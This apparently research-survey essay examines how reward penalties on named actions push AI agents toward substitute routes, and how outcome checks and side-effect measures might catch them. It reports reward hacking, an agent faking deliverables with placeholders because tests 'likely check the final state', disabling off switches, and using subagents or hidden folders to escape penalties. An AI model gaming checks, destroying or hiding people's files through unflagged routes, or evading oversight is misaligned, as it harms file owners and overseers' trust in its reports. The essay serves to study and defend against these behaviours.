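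In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, stricter checks, protected scoring files and less access to irrelevant files cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, and task success barely changed. Among models whose reasoning was visible, 72% of exploits came with an explicit justification, usually about saving time, so anyone relying on the reasoning to find exploits would have missed the other 28%.

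*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised their developers, 16 of them told for the first time by the researchers involved. It mostly leaves out tests staged to provoke bad behavior. In one account, a system got around human oversight of a physical manipulation task. In another, a video game agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations that made it look as if it had succeeded. The closest parallel to moving a file out of sight is the paper's hypothetical cleaning robot, which has the goal of reducing visible clutter and hides things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

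The collection shows that such behavior occurs in many kinds of systems, including in work unrelated to safety. Dharna and colleagues chose the cases because they were surprising, so the number of cases doesn't show how common the behavior is. Like the benchmark, the collection is evidence that optimization finds gaps, but neither measures whether penalizing one action makes agents use an equivalent one more often.

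### The nearest existing designs

Several training methods already contain parts of the missing experiment. Besides repeating and waiting, *Lean4AgenticRL* penalizes commands that only print fixed text, turns in which the agent takes no action before the end, and rerunning a command when no tool call has changed anything in the meantime. These are all ways of padding an episode without making progress. A researcher could switch the penalties on one at a time and count the remaining kinds of padding after each, which would be an easy way to test substitution without putting files at risk.

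*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* penalizes repeated observations, which is a precedent for an experimental condition that penalizes outcomes. However, its penalty relies on impossible actions all returning the same message and leaving the environment unchanged. Deleting a file and emptying it can return different output, and both change the disk, so an experiment on files needs its own detector for lost content.

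The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) instead keeps violations out of the reward. It learns one value for an action's expected norm violations and another for its expected reward. It first narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. This prevents a large reward from outweighing a violation, which a fixed deduction can't guarantee. The method doesn't help when the list of violations is incomplete. If only the delete call counts as a violation, the agent still prefers emptying the file to asking the owner.

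### The missing experiment

A suitable experiment would run storage tasks like the disk-quota example in disposable containers. The agent could delete, write, move and compress files, and message the files' simulated owners. In most tasks, it could succeed either by destroying the only copy of someone's file or by using a slower method that preserves it. In the others, the user would ask it to remove worthless files, so an agent that had stopped deleting files would fail.

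The starting model should already complete a fair share of the tasks, which avoids the weakness of the TerminalBench result. Researchers should also run it several hundred times before training to see how often it destroys a file without using the delete tool. If it does so in one attempt in a hundred, it will probably learn to use that workaround during training. If it never does, researchers can't learn much about the incentive from the experiment.

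Five conditions would separate the main explanations. Each would use the same starting model, tasks and training algorithm.

| Condition | What costs the agent 5 points | What the condition is for |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Nothing | To see which routes training favours anyway |
| Name-based | Calling delete | To test the prediction |
| Name-based, no substitutes | Calling delete, when no other tool can destroy content | To see whether the penalty works when substitution is impossible |
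| Outcome-based | Losing an owner's content by any route | To check that the agent can learn the safe route |
| Random | Nothing in particular, with deductions as frequent as in the name-based condition | To see what deductions do regardless of their target |

A program separate from the penalty would have to measure the losses. It would record the content of every owned file in advance. After each test episode, it would run any scheduled jobs, restart the container, and check whether the owner could still read that content somewhere. The researchers would also report task success, messages to owners, and episodes in which the agent did nothing. They should measure these at several points in training, because an early shift toward asking can reverse.

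The main result could be a single number, the share of prevented deletions that come back as losses by other routes:

q = (U_name − U_none) / (D_none − D_name)

D is the percentage of episodes in which the agent destroys a file with the delete tool, and U is the percentage in which it does so in any other way. The subscripts refer to the name-based condition and the condition with no penalty. In the disk-quota example, deletion falls from 51.7% to 0.7% and emptying rises from 46.8% to 96.1%, so q is 49.3 / 51.0, or about 0.97. This means that emptying replaces nearly all of the prevented deletions. A q of 0 would mean that the penalty reduced deletions without increasing losses by other methods. A negative q would mean that it also reduced losses by those other methods, as it would if the agent had learned that people want their files kept.

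Researchers should decide before training starts what result would count against the hypothesis. A reasonable choice is a fall of at least half in delete calls, with the whole 95% confidence interval for q below 0.2, so that at least four in five prevented deletions stay prevented. This result would count only if the agents still completed their tasks and had tried the unlisted routes often enough during training to learn from them. The outcome-based condition must also reduce losses. Otherwise, the safe route may have been too hard to learn, and the comparison shows little. If losses by other routes rise just as much under random deductions, the penalty's target didn't cause the rise.

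Showing that substitution is absent takes more runs than showing that it is large. Suppose the standard deviation between runs in the same condition is 10 percentage points. With five runs per condition, the difference in U between two conditions is uncertain by about 15 points either way. That is precise enough to detect the 49-point rise in the example, but not to show that q is below 0.2. With twenty runs per condition, the uncertainty falls to about 6 points, which would be enough if the true value of q is near 0. Twenty runs for each of the two conditions in the formula and five for each of the others make 55 runs, or 660,000 episodes at Tu and Tu's 12,000 episodes per run.

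A follow-up could take the agents from the name-based condition, add emptying to the list, and keep training. If losses moved to a third route, the experiment would reproduce the patching cycle with real tools and files. Another follow-up could repeat the main comparison with a larger model. A larger model may be better at inferring what the penalty is for, which would lower q, but it may also try more of the unlisted routes, which would raise q.

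## Penalizing lost options instead of named actions

In the disk-quota example, a deduction for lost content made asking the owner the best choice, but only because the designer had decided beforehand which content mattered. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers studying side effects, the unwanted changes an agent makes while doing its task, looked for penalties that didn't require such a decision. Their main idea was to penalize an agent for the options it closes off. Emptying a file and deleting it both remove the option of reading its contents, so the penalty applies whichever call the agent uses.

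Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the general form of such a reward:

reward = r(s_t, a_t) − β · d(s_{t+1}; s′_{t+1})

Here r is the task reward for action a_t in state s_t, and s_{t+1} is the state that follows. The designer measures change against the baseline state s′_{t+1}. The deviation measure d gives the size of the change, and β sets how heavily to penalize it.

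The formula subtracts points instead of forbidding actions, because some tasks require irreversible steps. In Krakovna and colleagues' examples, an agent crossing a room can walk around a vase, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking through the vase but not the reward for making the omelette. Permanently deleting a former client's medical details at the owner's request is likewise an irreversible step that the task requires.

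### Relative reachability

The reachability of state y from state x measures how easily the agent can get from x to y:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N]

N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach the state, E is the average over chance events, and γ_r is a discount between 0 and 1. With γ_r = 0.9, a state three steps away has a reachability of about 0.73. A state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ_r is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching the state, regardless of how many steps it takes.

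A designer could simply charge the agent 1 − R(s; s′), the difficulty of returning to the baseline. But this charge reaches its maximum with the first irreversible action, whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred. After destroying one file, the agent would have no reason to spare the others. Krakovna and colleagues therefore average over all states:

d_RR(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σ_x max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

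The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states. For each state x, the loss is the reachability of x from the baseline minus its reachability from the current state, or zero if x has become more reachable. S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states in it.

For example, suppose a file system has one file, which can be kept, emptied or deleted. Each change takes one step. After a deletion, the agent can create an empty file with the old name, but it can't restore the content. The baseline is the kept file, and γ_r is 0.9.

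| Target state x | R from kept | R from emptied | R from deleted | Loss after emptying | Loss after deleting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Emptied | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Deleted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Both actions lose one state out of three, so both have a penalty of 1/3. If β is 15 and the agent receives the penalty once, each action reduces its reward by 5 points. In the disk-quota example, this gives the same rewards as the penalty for lost content. If the agent could restore the file from a backup in three steps, the penalty would fall to about 0.09, or 1.4 points.

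The penalty grows with the amount of damage, but not in proportion. Suppose there are many files, each either kept or permanently lost, and γ_r is set to 1. Destroying k files makes a fraction 1 − 1/2^k of all states unreachable. Deleting the first file adds 0.5 to the penalty, the second adds 0.25, and the eleventh adds about 0.0005. A script that wipes a thousand files would receive at most twice the penalty for deleting one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could help, but somebody would then have to choose the weights.

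### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. These are extra reward functions that the agent does not pursue. They serve only to measure what it could achieve if it tried. The method's name is attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write it as

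R_AUP(s, a) = R_task(s, a) − (λ/N) · Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

N is now the number of auxiliary goals, and ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect for goal i by taking action a now and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The penalty is therefore the average change in the agent's ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, compared with doing nothing. The 2019 version instead divides the sum of the changes by the agent's total ability after doing nothing, so that λ has a similar meaning in different environments.

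Suppose the two auxiliary goals are opening the document and having free disk space. Each is worth 1, multiplied by 0.9 for every step needed before the agent can achieve it. If the agent does nothing, it can still open the document, which is worth 1, and free space is one step away, which is worth 0.9. Deleting the document changes these values to 0 and 1, an average change of 0.55. Emptying the document in one step has the same effect. Compressing other files leaves the first value at 1 and raises the second to 1, an average change of 0.05.

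AUP also avoids the problem of bulk deletion when it has one goal for each file. The penalty for destroying k of N files is then about k/N, so a script that wipes a thousand files receives a thousand times the penalty for a single deletion.

Turner and his co-authors generated their goals at random, on the theory that damage interferes with many goals at once. Spilled paint, for instance, gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor. In one of their small test worlds, five random goals were enough.

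Because the formula takes an absolute value, it penalizes the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. Turner and colleagues included gains to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing afterwards, so avoiding shutdown would count as a gain, which a penalty on losses alone would miss. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also impede desirable changes. For example, an agent that recovers a lost folder for its owner may be penalized as much as one that destroys it.

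### Choosing the baseline

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works when the agent is the only source of change, but otherwise it gives the agent a reason to interfere with other people. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Eating the dish is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt. In an office, the same baseline would reward an agent for blocking a colleague from deleting her own old drafts.

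A designer can avoid this by comparing the current state with an imagined one where the agent has done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi there too, so the agent has no reason to touch it. But this inaction baseline can cause offsetting, in which the agent undoes a desired effect to return to the baseline. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' worlds, a vase travels toward the end of a belt, where it will break, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the imagined world, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every step. The agent lifts the vase off, collects the reward, and puts the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent rewarded for rescuing a document from a folder that will soon be wiped could then return the document to the folder.

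One version of relative reachability avoids offsetting even with the inaction baseline. If γ_r is 1 and only losses count, lifting the vase incurs no penalty because the agent could put it back, so the agent has no penalty to offset. Turner and colleagues introduced a more general remedy, the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares the current state with the one that would have followed if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action. It penalizes each change once, when the agent makes it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later.

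That remedy also removes a reason to repair mistakes. Suppose an agent causes avoidable damage and then notices that the damage can be undone. Under the inaction baseline, repairing the damage ends the recurring penalty. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent has already been penalized for the damage, and repairing it doesn't reduce that penalty. If gained options count as well as lost ones, the agent is penalized again for the repair.

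### Simulating inaction to catch delayed effects

The stepwise baseline can miss a scheduled deletion. Suppose that at step 4 the agent creates a job that will delete a file three steps later. Right after step 4, the file is readable with or without the job, so a direct comparison shows no loss. When the job runs at step 7, the baseline for that step starts from a state in which the job was already pending, so the file disappears in the baseline too and the agent is never penalized for the deletion.

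Krakovna and colleagues close this gap with inaction rollouts. After each action, they simulate doing nothing from the current state and from the baseline, and compare what happens in the two simulations. The comparison uses a discounted average over the simulated future:

RV_x(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_k γ^k · V_x(s_k)

The sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and s_k is the state reached from s after doing nothing for k steps. V_x is the quantity that the deviation measure compares. In relative reachability, it is the reachability of state x, and in AUP, it is the attainable reward for goal x.

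We can set V to 1 while the content is recoverable and 0 afterwards. With the job pending, V is 1 for three steps and then 0, so RV is 1 − γ³. Without the job, RV is 1. The difference is γ³, or about 0.97 if γ is 0.99, while immediate deletion gives a difference of 1. The penalty for scheduling the deletion is therefore nearly as large as the penalty for deleting immediately.

The discount limits this protection. A deletion scheduled to run after 500 steps incurs less than 1% of the penalty for an immediate one, although the owner loses the same file. A designer who cares about losses next month has to set γ very close to 1 and simulate a month. Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at a single later moment, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after that moment.

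Skipping the simulation can cause large errors. In an example from *Conservative Agency*, an agent has two steps to disable an off switch, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. A one-step comparison gives disabling the switch a penalty of 1, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it on the next step. Comparing with the shutdown that would follow if the agent kept doing nothing gives a penalty of 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at the discount Turner and colleagues used in their experiments.

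Doing nothing is also a poor baseline when it leads to disaster. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where letting go of the wheel causes a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. Similarly, an agent moving an archive off a disk that will be wiped tonight could destroy the remaining files without penalty, because they would be lost if it did nothing.

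### Results in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of three baselines and three deviation measures in tiny grid worlds. They trained each agent for 10,000 episodes, repeated this 20 times, and scaled the results so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one. One world contained a box that the agent could push into a corner, where it would be stuck, or to the side, which meant taking a slightly longer route. Simple unreachability scored 0 there with every baseline, because pushing the box in either direction was irreversible. Relative reachability and AUP scored close to 1.

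Both of these measures scored 0 in the sushi world with the starting-state baseline. The standard discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 in the vase world with the inaction baseline. Both measures did well in all three worlds with the stepwise baseline.

These experiments are better evidence that the faults exist than that the fixes work. Krakovna and colleagues built each world to expose one bad incentive, and they say there may be others. They also gave the agents a perfect model of what doing nothing would lead to. They chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the true objective, but a designer who could measure that objective would have little need for the penalty.

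Turner and colleagues used five grid worlds, 30 random auxiliary goals and episodes of up to 20 steps. Reaching the goal earned 1 point, and a hidden score deducted 2 for the side effect. AUP with simulated inaction got the best outcome in all five worlds. The original form of relative reachability failed in two, disabling an off switch in one and putting the vase back on the belt in the other. Turner and colleagues attributed these failures to its baseline and to its not penalizing gains, and expected it to pass with their design choices. Krakovna and colleagues' revised paper confirms this for the vase. The inaction trap also appeared, as an AUP agent without a simulator never reached the goal when λ was above 1.

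The largest test used SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread. Its levels have billions of possible states. The agent earned reward for creating grey cells or removing red ones, while a hidden score measured how much it changed green patterns from how they would have developed on their own. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli used a single auxiliary reward instead of many random goals. They let the agent wander for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it had seen into one number, and used that number as the reward. Training took five million steps on most tasks. The comparison agent used the same algorithm without a penalty.

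| SafeLife task | Side effects with AUP, as a share of those without it | Task reward with AUP |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells, easy levels | 27.8% | Higher |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The results vary widely, and even the best one leaves more than a quarter of the damage. Turner and colleagues also tried penalizing any difference from the starting state. This reduced side effects more than AUP did on the second and fourth tasks, though the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward. Comparing with the starting state may therefore be good enough for a container in which only the agent changes anything.

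The results have other limits. Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the same eight levels they had trained on, and performance varied between sets of levels. Using four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than using one, and they could not explain why. They raised λ gradually to 0.1 during training. A final value of 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher values it stopped moving.

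### Learning reversibility from experience

An agent can also estimate reversibility from its own history. *Learning to Undo* describes a method that Grinsztajn and colleagues introduced in 2021, in which a classifier predicts which of two observations from the same episode came first. If a setting is switched on and off repeatedly, either order is equally likely, so the prediction stays near 50%. But when a file is full in one observation and empty in the other, the full one nearly always came first. A prediction near 100% suggests that the change is irreversible, whichever tool made it. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) uses a related classifier to check whether an agent is in a state it cannot leave, so that it can ask a person to step in.

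The method treats an action as irreversible if agents never undo it, even when they could. If no agent in the training data ever restored a file from the recycle bin, moving a file there looks permanent. *Learning to Undo* lists this dependence on the agent's own behavior as a weakness, along with the method's short time window, its single cut-off for all situations, and its lack of any way to reverse a damaging step.

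The replacement it proposed in October 2025 is the estimate described earlier, Φ, which counts how often a state returns within K steps. The agent loses λ · (1 − Φ) for each action, and when an action looks bad enough, the software puts the agent back where it was. The method reduced falls by more than 99.8% in a standard exercise where an agent walks along a cliff, and illegal moves by at least 99.9% in another where a taxi picks up passengers. Both worlds are small enough for the agent to store its estimates in a table. When the researchers removed parts of the method, they found that putting the agent back accounted for most of the improvement, so the results are little evidence of how well the penalty works on its own.

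In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) keep the structure of AUP but change its components. They object that the original method needs an optimal value function for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose λ, and offers no guarantee about how often violations occur. They replace the values with scores from other models and compare each action's scores with those of a cautious default. After each action, λ rises if the observed loss is above a chosen target and falls if it is below. Their method selects actions during deployment and does not train the agent, but a similar adjustment of λ might help a designer avoid both a useless penalty and the inaction trap.

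For language-model agents, researchers now mostly rely on written records of what can be reversed instead of computing reversibility. *POLAR* searches its catalogue for calls that would reverse a proposed one. It gives full credit for an exact inverse, less for a call that only compensates, and none for an effect on the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi likewise rely on what an organisation declares about its backups. Kovalenko and Redchych observe that language-model researchers have mostly considered reversibility when evaluating agents, not when training them. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of relative reachability or AUP in training an agent that manages real files.

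### Acting through a subagent

Both measures depend on what the agent itself could do. Armstrong argues in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* that an agent can therefore get around them by building a second agent (a subagent) to do the work.

His example is a grid world in which a robot is rewarded for reaching a blue button and penalized whenever its ability to reach a red button changes. Under the stepwise baseline without rollouts, the robot builds a second robot from nearby parts. Building incurs no penalty because the first robot's route to the red button stays the same length. It programs the second robot to wait two turns before acting, so switching it on incurs no penalty either. From then on the first robot does nothing, which matches the baseline, so the penalty stays at zero whatever the second robot does.

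Simulating the future helps only if the simulation matches what the first robot will do. If the simulation assumes some other policy, the second robot can behave well in the simulation and act without restriction in reality. If it assumes inaction, the simulation matches reality and this trick fails. Armstrong shows that subagents can still hide gains in ability, though not losses. For example, a robot that gives away its own legs is penalized because it can no longer reach the red button.

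He concludes that his argument is a bigger problem for AUP, which tries to limit an agent's power, than for relative reachability, which tries to preserve its options. This is fairly encouraging for protecting files. If an agent starts a cleanup agent that will destroy someone's documents, a simulation in which the first agent then does nothing still includes the cleanup agent's work, so the loss of options appears as soon as the first agent starts it.

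Relative reachability still measures the agent's options, not the owner's. Suppose an agent, or a helper that obeys it, moves the only copy of a contract to a folder that the owner can't open. The agent could move it back at any time, so the penalty stays close to zero even though the owner has lost access to the contract. To penalize this, a designer would have to measure what the owner can still do.

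One commenter on Armstrong's post considered dropping the comparison with inaction, but noted that the agent would then have a reason to stop people from becoming good at the auxiliary goals, because the formula doesn't distinguish people from subagents. Another compared the problem to deciding who is responsible when a couple's son breaks a vase, and expected that a robust measure would require detailed knowledge of the environment. A third disagreed and cited evidence that simple measures already scale to complex environments. That evidence answers Armstrong only if building a subagent was possible and useful in those environments.

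Armstrong doubts that defining "subagent" would solve the problem, because a boulder that the robot sets rolling can do the same job. He also describes versions without a second agent, such as a robot that makes itself unable to turn so it can pass near the red button without gaining the ability to press it. An agent learning by trial and error is unlikely to find such designs, but coding agents routinely start scripts and helpers.

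### States on a real computer

Relative reachability also depends on what the designer counts as a state. If the state includes a command history that only grows, the agent can never return to an earlier state after running a command. Reading a file then makes states unreachable, just as deleting it does. In the one-file example, emptying and deleting the file received the same penalty only because the agent could recreate an empty file. If the agent can't create files, deleting makes two of the three states unreachable and emptying makes only one unreachable. The penalty for deleting is then twice as high, so the agent again has a reason to prefer emptying.

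A subtler problem is that reachability is defined as a maximum over every possible policy, including one that happens to write the lost contract word for word into the empty file. If a tool can write any text in a single call, the state where the contract was kept is one step away from the state where the file was emptied. Undiscounted relative reachability would then be zero, even though nobody remembers the text. The definition needs to be restricted to policies that the agent could find with the information it has.

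Krakovna and colleagues' experiments happen to avoid this because their agents count a state as reachable only after observing transitions that lead to it. Even with the restriction, an agent that has just read the contract could retype it from the conversation, but only until the episode ends.

AUP needs no list of states, but it depends on how the designer encodes what the agent observes. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues replaced the trained compression network with a random formula. This still cut side effects by 48% on the task with randomly appearing cells, but it made no difference on the task of removing red cells. For an agent that works with files, an auxiliary goal based on folder listings would not change if the agent emptied a document.

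The most obvious obstacle is the amount of computation. Exact relative reachability compares every pair of states. With only 20 files that can each be kept, emptied or deleted, there are about 3.5 billion states and 12 billion billion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues call the exact computation intractable beyond grid worlds and propose using a set of representative states instead. AUP needs only one learned value function per goal, so it scales better, as its use in SafeLife shows.

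Both measures also require an estimate of what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. This is hard to predict in the outside world but feasible in a training container, where the developer can copy the container and let the copy run. Tu and Tu's runs contained up to 240,000 calls each, so simulating inaction with and without each call would take up to 480,000 extra simulations per run. A developer could avoid most of these simulations by checking only at the end of an episode, but then wouldn't know which call caused the loss.

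### Which substitutes the measures would catch

The table applies when the file has no other copy, the state or the auxiliary goals include the file's content, and retyping lost text does not count as recovering it. The measures in the second column use the stepwise baseline with simulated inaction.

| Substitute for the flagged action | Relative reachability or AUP | Learned reversibility estimate |
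|---|---|---|
| Emptying or overwriting a file | Yes | Yes, after enough examples in which the content never came back |
| Moving it to a directory wiped at restart | Only if the simulation includes a restart | Unreliable, because agents often reverse moves |
| Scheduling its removal | Yes, but less for distant jobs | Unreliable, because the estimate covers the new job and not the later loss |
| Having a script or another agent destroy it | Yes, if the loss occurs within the simulation | Yes, if the loss occurs before the next observation |
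| Moving it where only the agent can open it | No | No, if agents sometimes move files back |
| Sending a message by another route | Only if the state or goals include what recipients have received | Only if the observations include what recipients have received |

These measures work poorly for messages. If the state includes what each recipient has received, every delivered message rules out the states in which that person had not received it. A lunch invitation and a leaked list of salaries then receive about the same penalty. The measures would penalize a message sent through a calendar event just as they would one sent by email, but they can't separate harmful messages from harmless ones unless the designer specifies who may learn what.

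## Checking effects inside a training environment

Relative reachability and AUP both estimate what an agent could still do. Inside a training container, a developer can often check the agent's effects directly, because they control every file, mailbox and clock. This makes an outcome-based penalty fairly simple to build. A program records what people would miss, lets the agent work, and then checks whether any of it is gone.

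### A state comparison step by step

The designer first lists the protected items, content whose loss would matter to someone. In the disk-quota example, these are other people's files. Before the episode, a checking program saves a copy of each item outside the container and computes its hash, a short code derived from the content. Identical contents have identical hashes, and changing even one letter almost certainly changes the hash. The agent must have no access to the copies or hashes, because it could hide a loss by editing them.

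The designer also sets how much of each item the agent may remove, so that the check can subtract changes the task called for. A file the user wants deleted gets an allowance of 1. Any other file gets a small allowance, such as 0.1, so that the agent isn't penalized for correcting a spelling mistake.

After the episode, the program hashes everything the item's owner can read or restore, under any name and in any folder. If one of these hashes matches the item's, the content survived. Otherwise, the program calculates what share of the saved text is missing.

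```
Before the episode, for each protected item i:
    saved[i]   = copy of i, kept outside the container
    allowed[i] = share of i that the task lets the agent remove

After the episode, in a copy of the container:
    run pending jobs and restart
    charge = 0
    for each protected item i:
        readable = everything the owner of i can read or restore
        if hash(saved[i]) matches the hash of anything in readable:
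            loss = 0
        else:
            loss = share of saved[i] missing from readable
        if loss > allowed[i]:
            charge = charge + λ · loss
    reward = R_task − charge
```

This procedure doesn't use tool names, so deleting the large file, emptying it and having a script destroy it all give a loss of 1. With λ = 5, deleting is worth 4.9, emptying 4.8 and asking the owner 6.4, the same as under the penalty for lost content described earlier. The agent is also penalized for moving a contract to a folder that only it can open, because the search covers only what the owner can open. Relative reachability barely penalizes that move.

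The search has to be thorough, or it will penalize safe behavior. When the agent asks the owner and then compresses files, the compressed versions have new hashes. If the program can't unpack them, it counts the files as lost and deducts at least 5 points from every successful attempt. Asking is then worth at most 6.4 − 0.7 × 5 = 2.9, so the agent does better by deleting the file.

Some files disappear for reasons unrelated to the agent, such as a nightly cleanup. The program can run a second container in which the agent does nothing, and skip any item that also disappears there.

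The agent in *Tmax* that replaced its lost source documents with placeholders shows why the program should compare contents. It did this after training, during an evaluation on the benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, and reasoned that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". A check for the expected filenames would have passed, but comparing hashes would have shown that all the original documents were missing. The real tests scored the attempt 0, but wrong figures in the handwritten invoice table could also have caused that score, so it doesn't show that the tests detected the missing documents.

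Weak checks are common when a language model writes the tasks. *Tmax* reports that another model reviewed its 14,601 generated tasks and judged that 76.4% had tests an agent could pass without fully completing the work. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the unrepaired tasks scored 59.8% on a separate set of terminal tasks. The same training recipe reached 65.6% after the faulty training tasks were repaired or dropped. The repairs also removed leaked answers, so stricter tests explain only part of the gain.

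### Recording changes below the level of commands

A comparison at the end shows what is missing but not when it went missing. YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built for agents, records changes as they happen. It sits between the agent's programs and the disk, so every file change passes through it, whether made by an editing tool, a shell command or a script. YoloFS stores the changes separately, leaves the original files untouched, and adds an entry to a journal.

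| Change | Journal entry | What the entry preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Emptying a file or opening it for writing | Stage | The path and a pointer to the earlier content |
| Deleting a file | Delete | The path and a pointer to the earlier content |
| Renaming a file | Rename | Both paths and a pointer to any file overwritten at the destination |

The entry depends on the operation that reaches the file system, so deleting a file with a shell command leaves the same entry as deleting it from a Python program. The entry for a rename also shows whether the renamed file replaced another one.

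The journal doesn't measure harm, since emptying a report and correcting its spelling both leave a stage entry. A designer still has to compare the old content with the new, but the journal shows which files to compare, and the untouched originals supply the old content. The version-control program Git would be a poor substitute because it tracks only selected files in one project and keeps its history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

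By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command, so the entries between two snapshots show what that command changed. To test whether this information helps an agent correct itself, Zhong and colleagues wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as one that formats code, also destroyed files. Claude Code, running the model Sonnet 4.6, saw a summary of the changes after each command and could return to an earlier snapshot. It noticed and undid the damage in 8 tasks. Without YoloFS, it avoided the damage in only one task, by asking the user first.

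In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, and the agent took this to be normal for a deployment. YoloFS still held the changes back, so a user could have rejected them. These three cases are a reason for reward designers to have someone other than the agent decide which files matter.

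The extra layer did not make routine file work harder. On 112 tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it, and with YoloFS it needed the user's permission less than half as often. The hidden-damage tests were small, with projects of 10 to 41 lines of code.

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS for deployment, where a user reviews the changes and decides whether to keep them. They did not use it to compute rewards. A training program could take the user's place by reading the journal, comparing the contents and discarding the container.

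### How benchmarks score final states

Several benchmarks already score agents by the state they leave behind, and some training methods use those scores as rewards. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested customer-service agents for a simulated shop and a simulated airline. The reward is the product of two factors, each 0 or 1:

r = r_action · r_output

r_action is 1 only if the final database is identical to the single correct one. r_output is 1 only if the agent gave the customer all the required information. Any unrequested change to the database therefore reduces the reward to 0, whichever tool the agent used.

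This strictness requires every task to have exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote each task until they found no ambiguity, and ran each shop task more than 40 times as a check. Clearing a shared disk would not fit this scheme because it has many acceptable outcomes. Yao and colleagues also point out that an agent can reach the correct database improperly, for example by issuing a return before the customer has confirmed it. τ-bench supports additional checks on actions, but according to *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), the main reward for most tasks doesn't include them.

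AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, runs a list of tests on the changes to its databases. The tests can accept more than one correct outcome, but whoever writes them has to anticipate every unwanted change. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) identifies two cases where the tests miss an unwanted change. In one task, the agent requests payment from coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The tests match each new request to an expected share but don't count the requests, so an agent that bills a coworker twice still passes.

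Abrich took correct solutions to 48 AppWorld tasks and repeated the last change in each. In six tasks, the repeat created an extra record and the tests still passed. Adding one count check to the tests for each kind of task caught all six duplicates without rejecting a correct solution. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the dinner task, and their reward formulas would give full reward for billing twice. Abrich trained no agents and chose his changes after reading the tests' code, so the results don't show how often such gaps occur or whether agents would learn to exploit them in training.

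Abrich's results on WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, show that a check can miss a side effect if the evidence is erased before the check runs. A script on the page set a flag if the agent changed a field outside the task, but submitting the form loaded a new page, which usually erased the flag. A check that ran only once, after submission, passed all 36 runs in which Abrich had filled in an extra field. A training environment should therefore keep a check's records where the agent's ordinary actions can't erase them. Abrich also cites a report, based on reading the code, that WorkArena's test for deleting a record would pass an agent that deleted unrelated records besides the right one.

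*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) checks for collateral changes in all 224 of its tasks, which use copies of services such as Slack, Box and Google Calendar. A program compares every database table before and after the task and lists the rows that the agent added, deleted or modified. The agent fails if it makes any change that the task didn't call for, except to fields on an ignore list, such as timestamps. In one task, the agent must delete a misfiled copy of a document and add a tag to the properly filed copy. The check accepts both changes, but it would fail an agent that also emptied a neighbouring file.

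In τ-bench, Yao and colleagues require the whole database to be identical, which seems to conflict with Pysklo and colleagues' claim that τ-bench checks only the target state and misses unrelated changes. A clearer difference is that Agent-Diff lists the expected changes, so it can ignore fields that vary harmlessly.

A pass-or-fail check is a poor penalty by itself because one stray tag fails the task just as a wiped folder does. After the first mistake, further damage adds no penalty. The check in the pseudocode avoids this by penalizing each lost item. Agent-Diff's copied services also leave out notifications, which Pysklo and colleagues consider irrelevant to evaluation, so the check can't detect whether moving a calendar event sent invitations to outsiders.

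### Running the clock forward

To catch a scheduled deletion, the program copies the container at the end of the episode, moves the copy's clock forward, and lets the scheduler run. It then restarts the copy and checks for missing content. The restart also clears the temporary directory, so the check catches files that the agent moved there.

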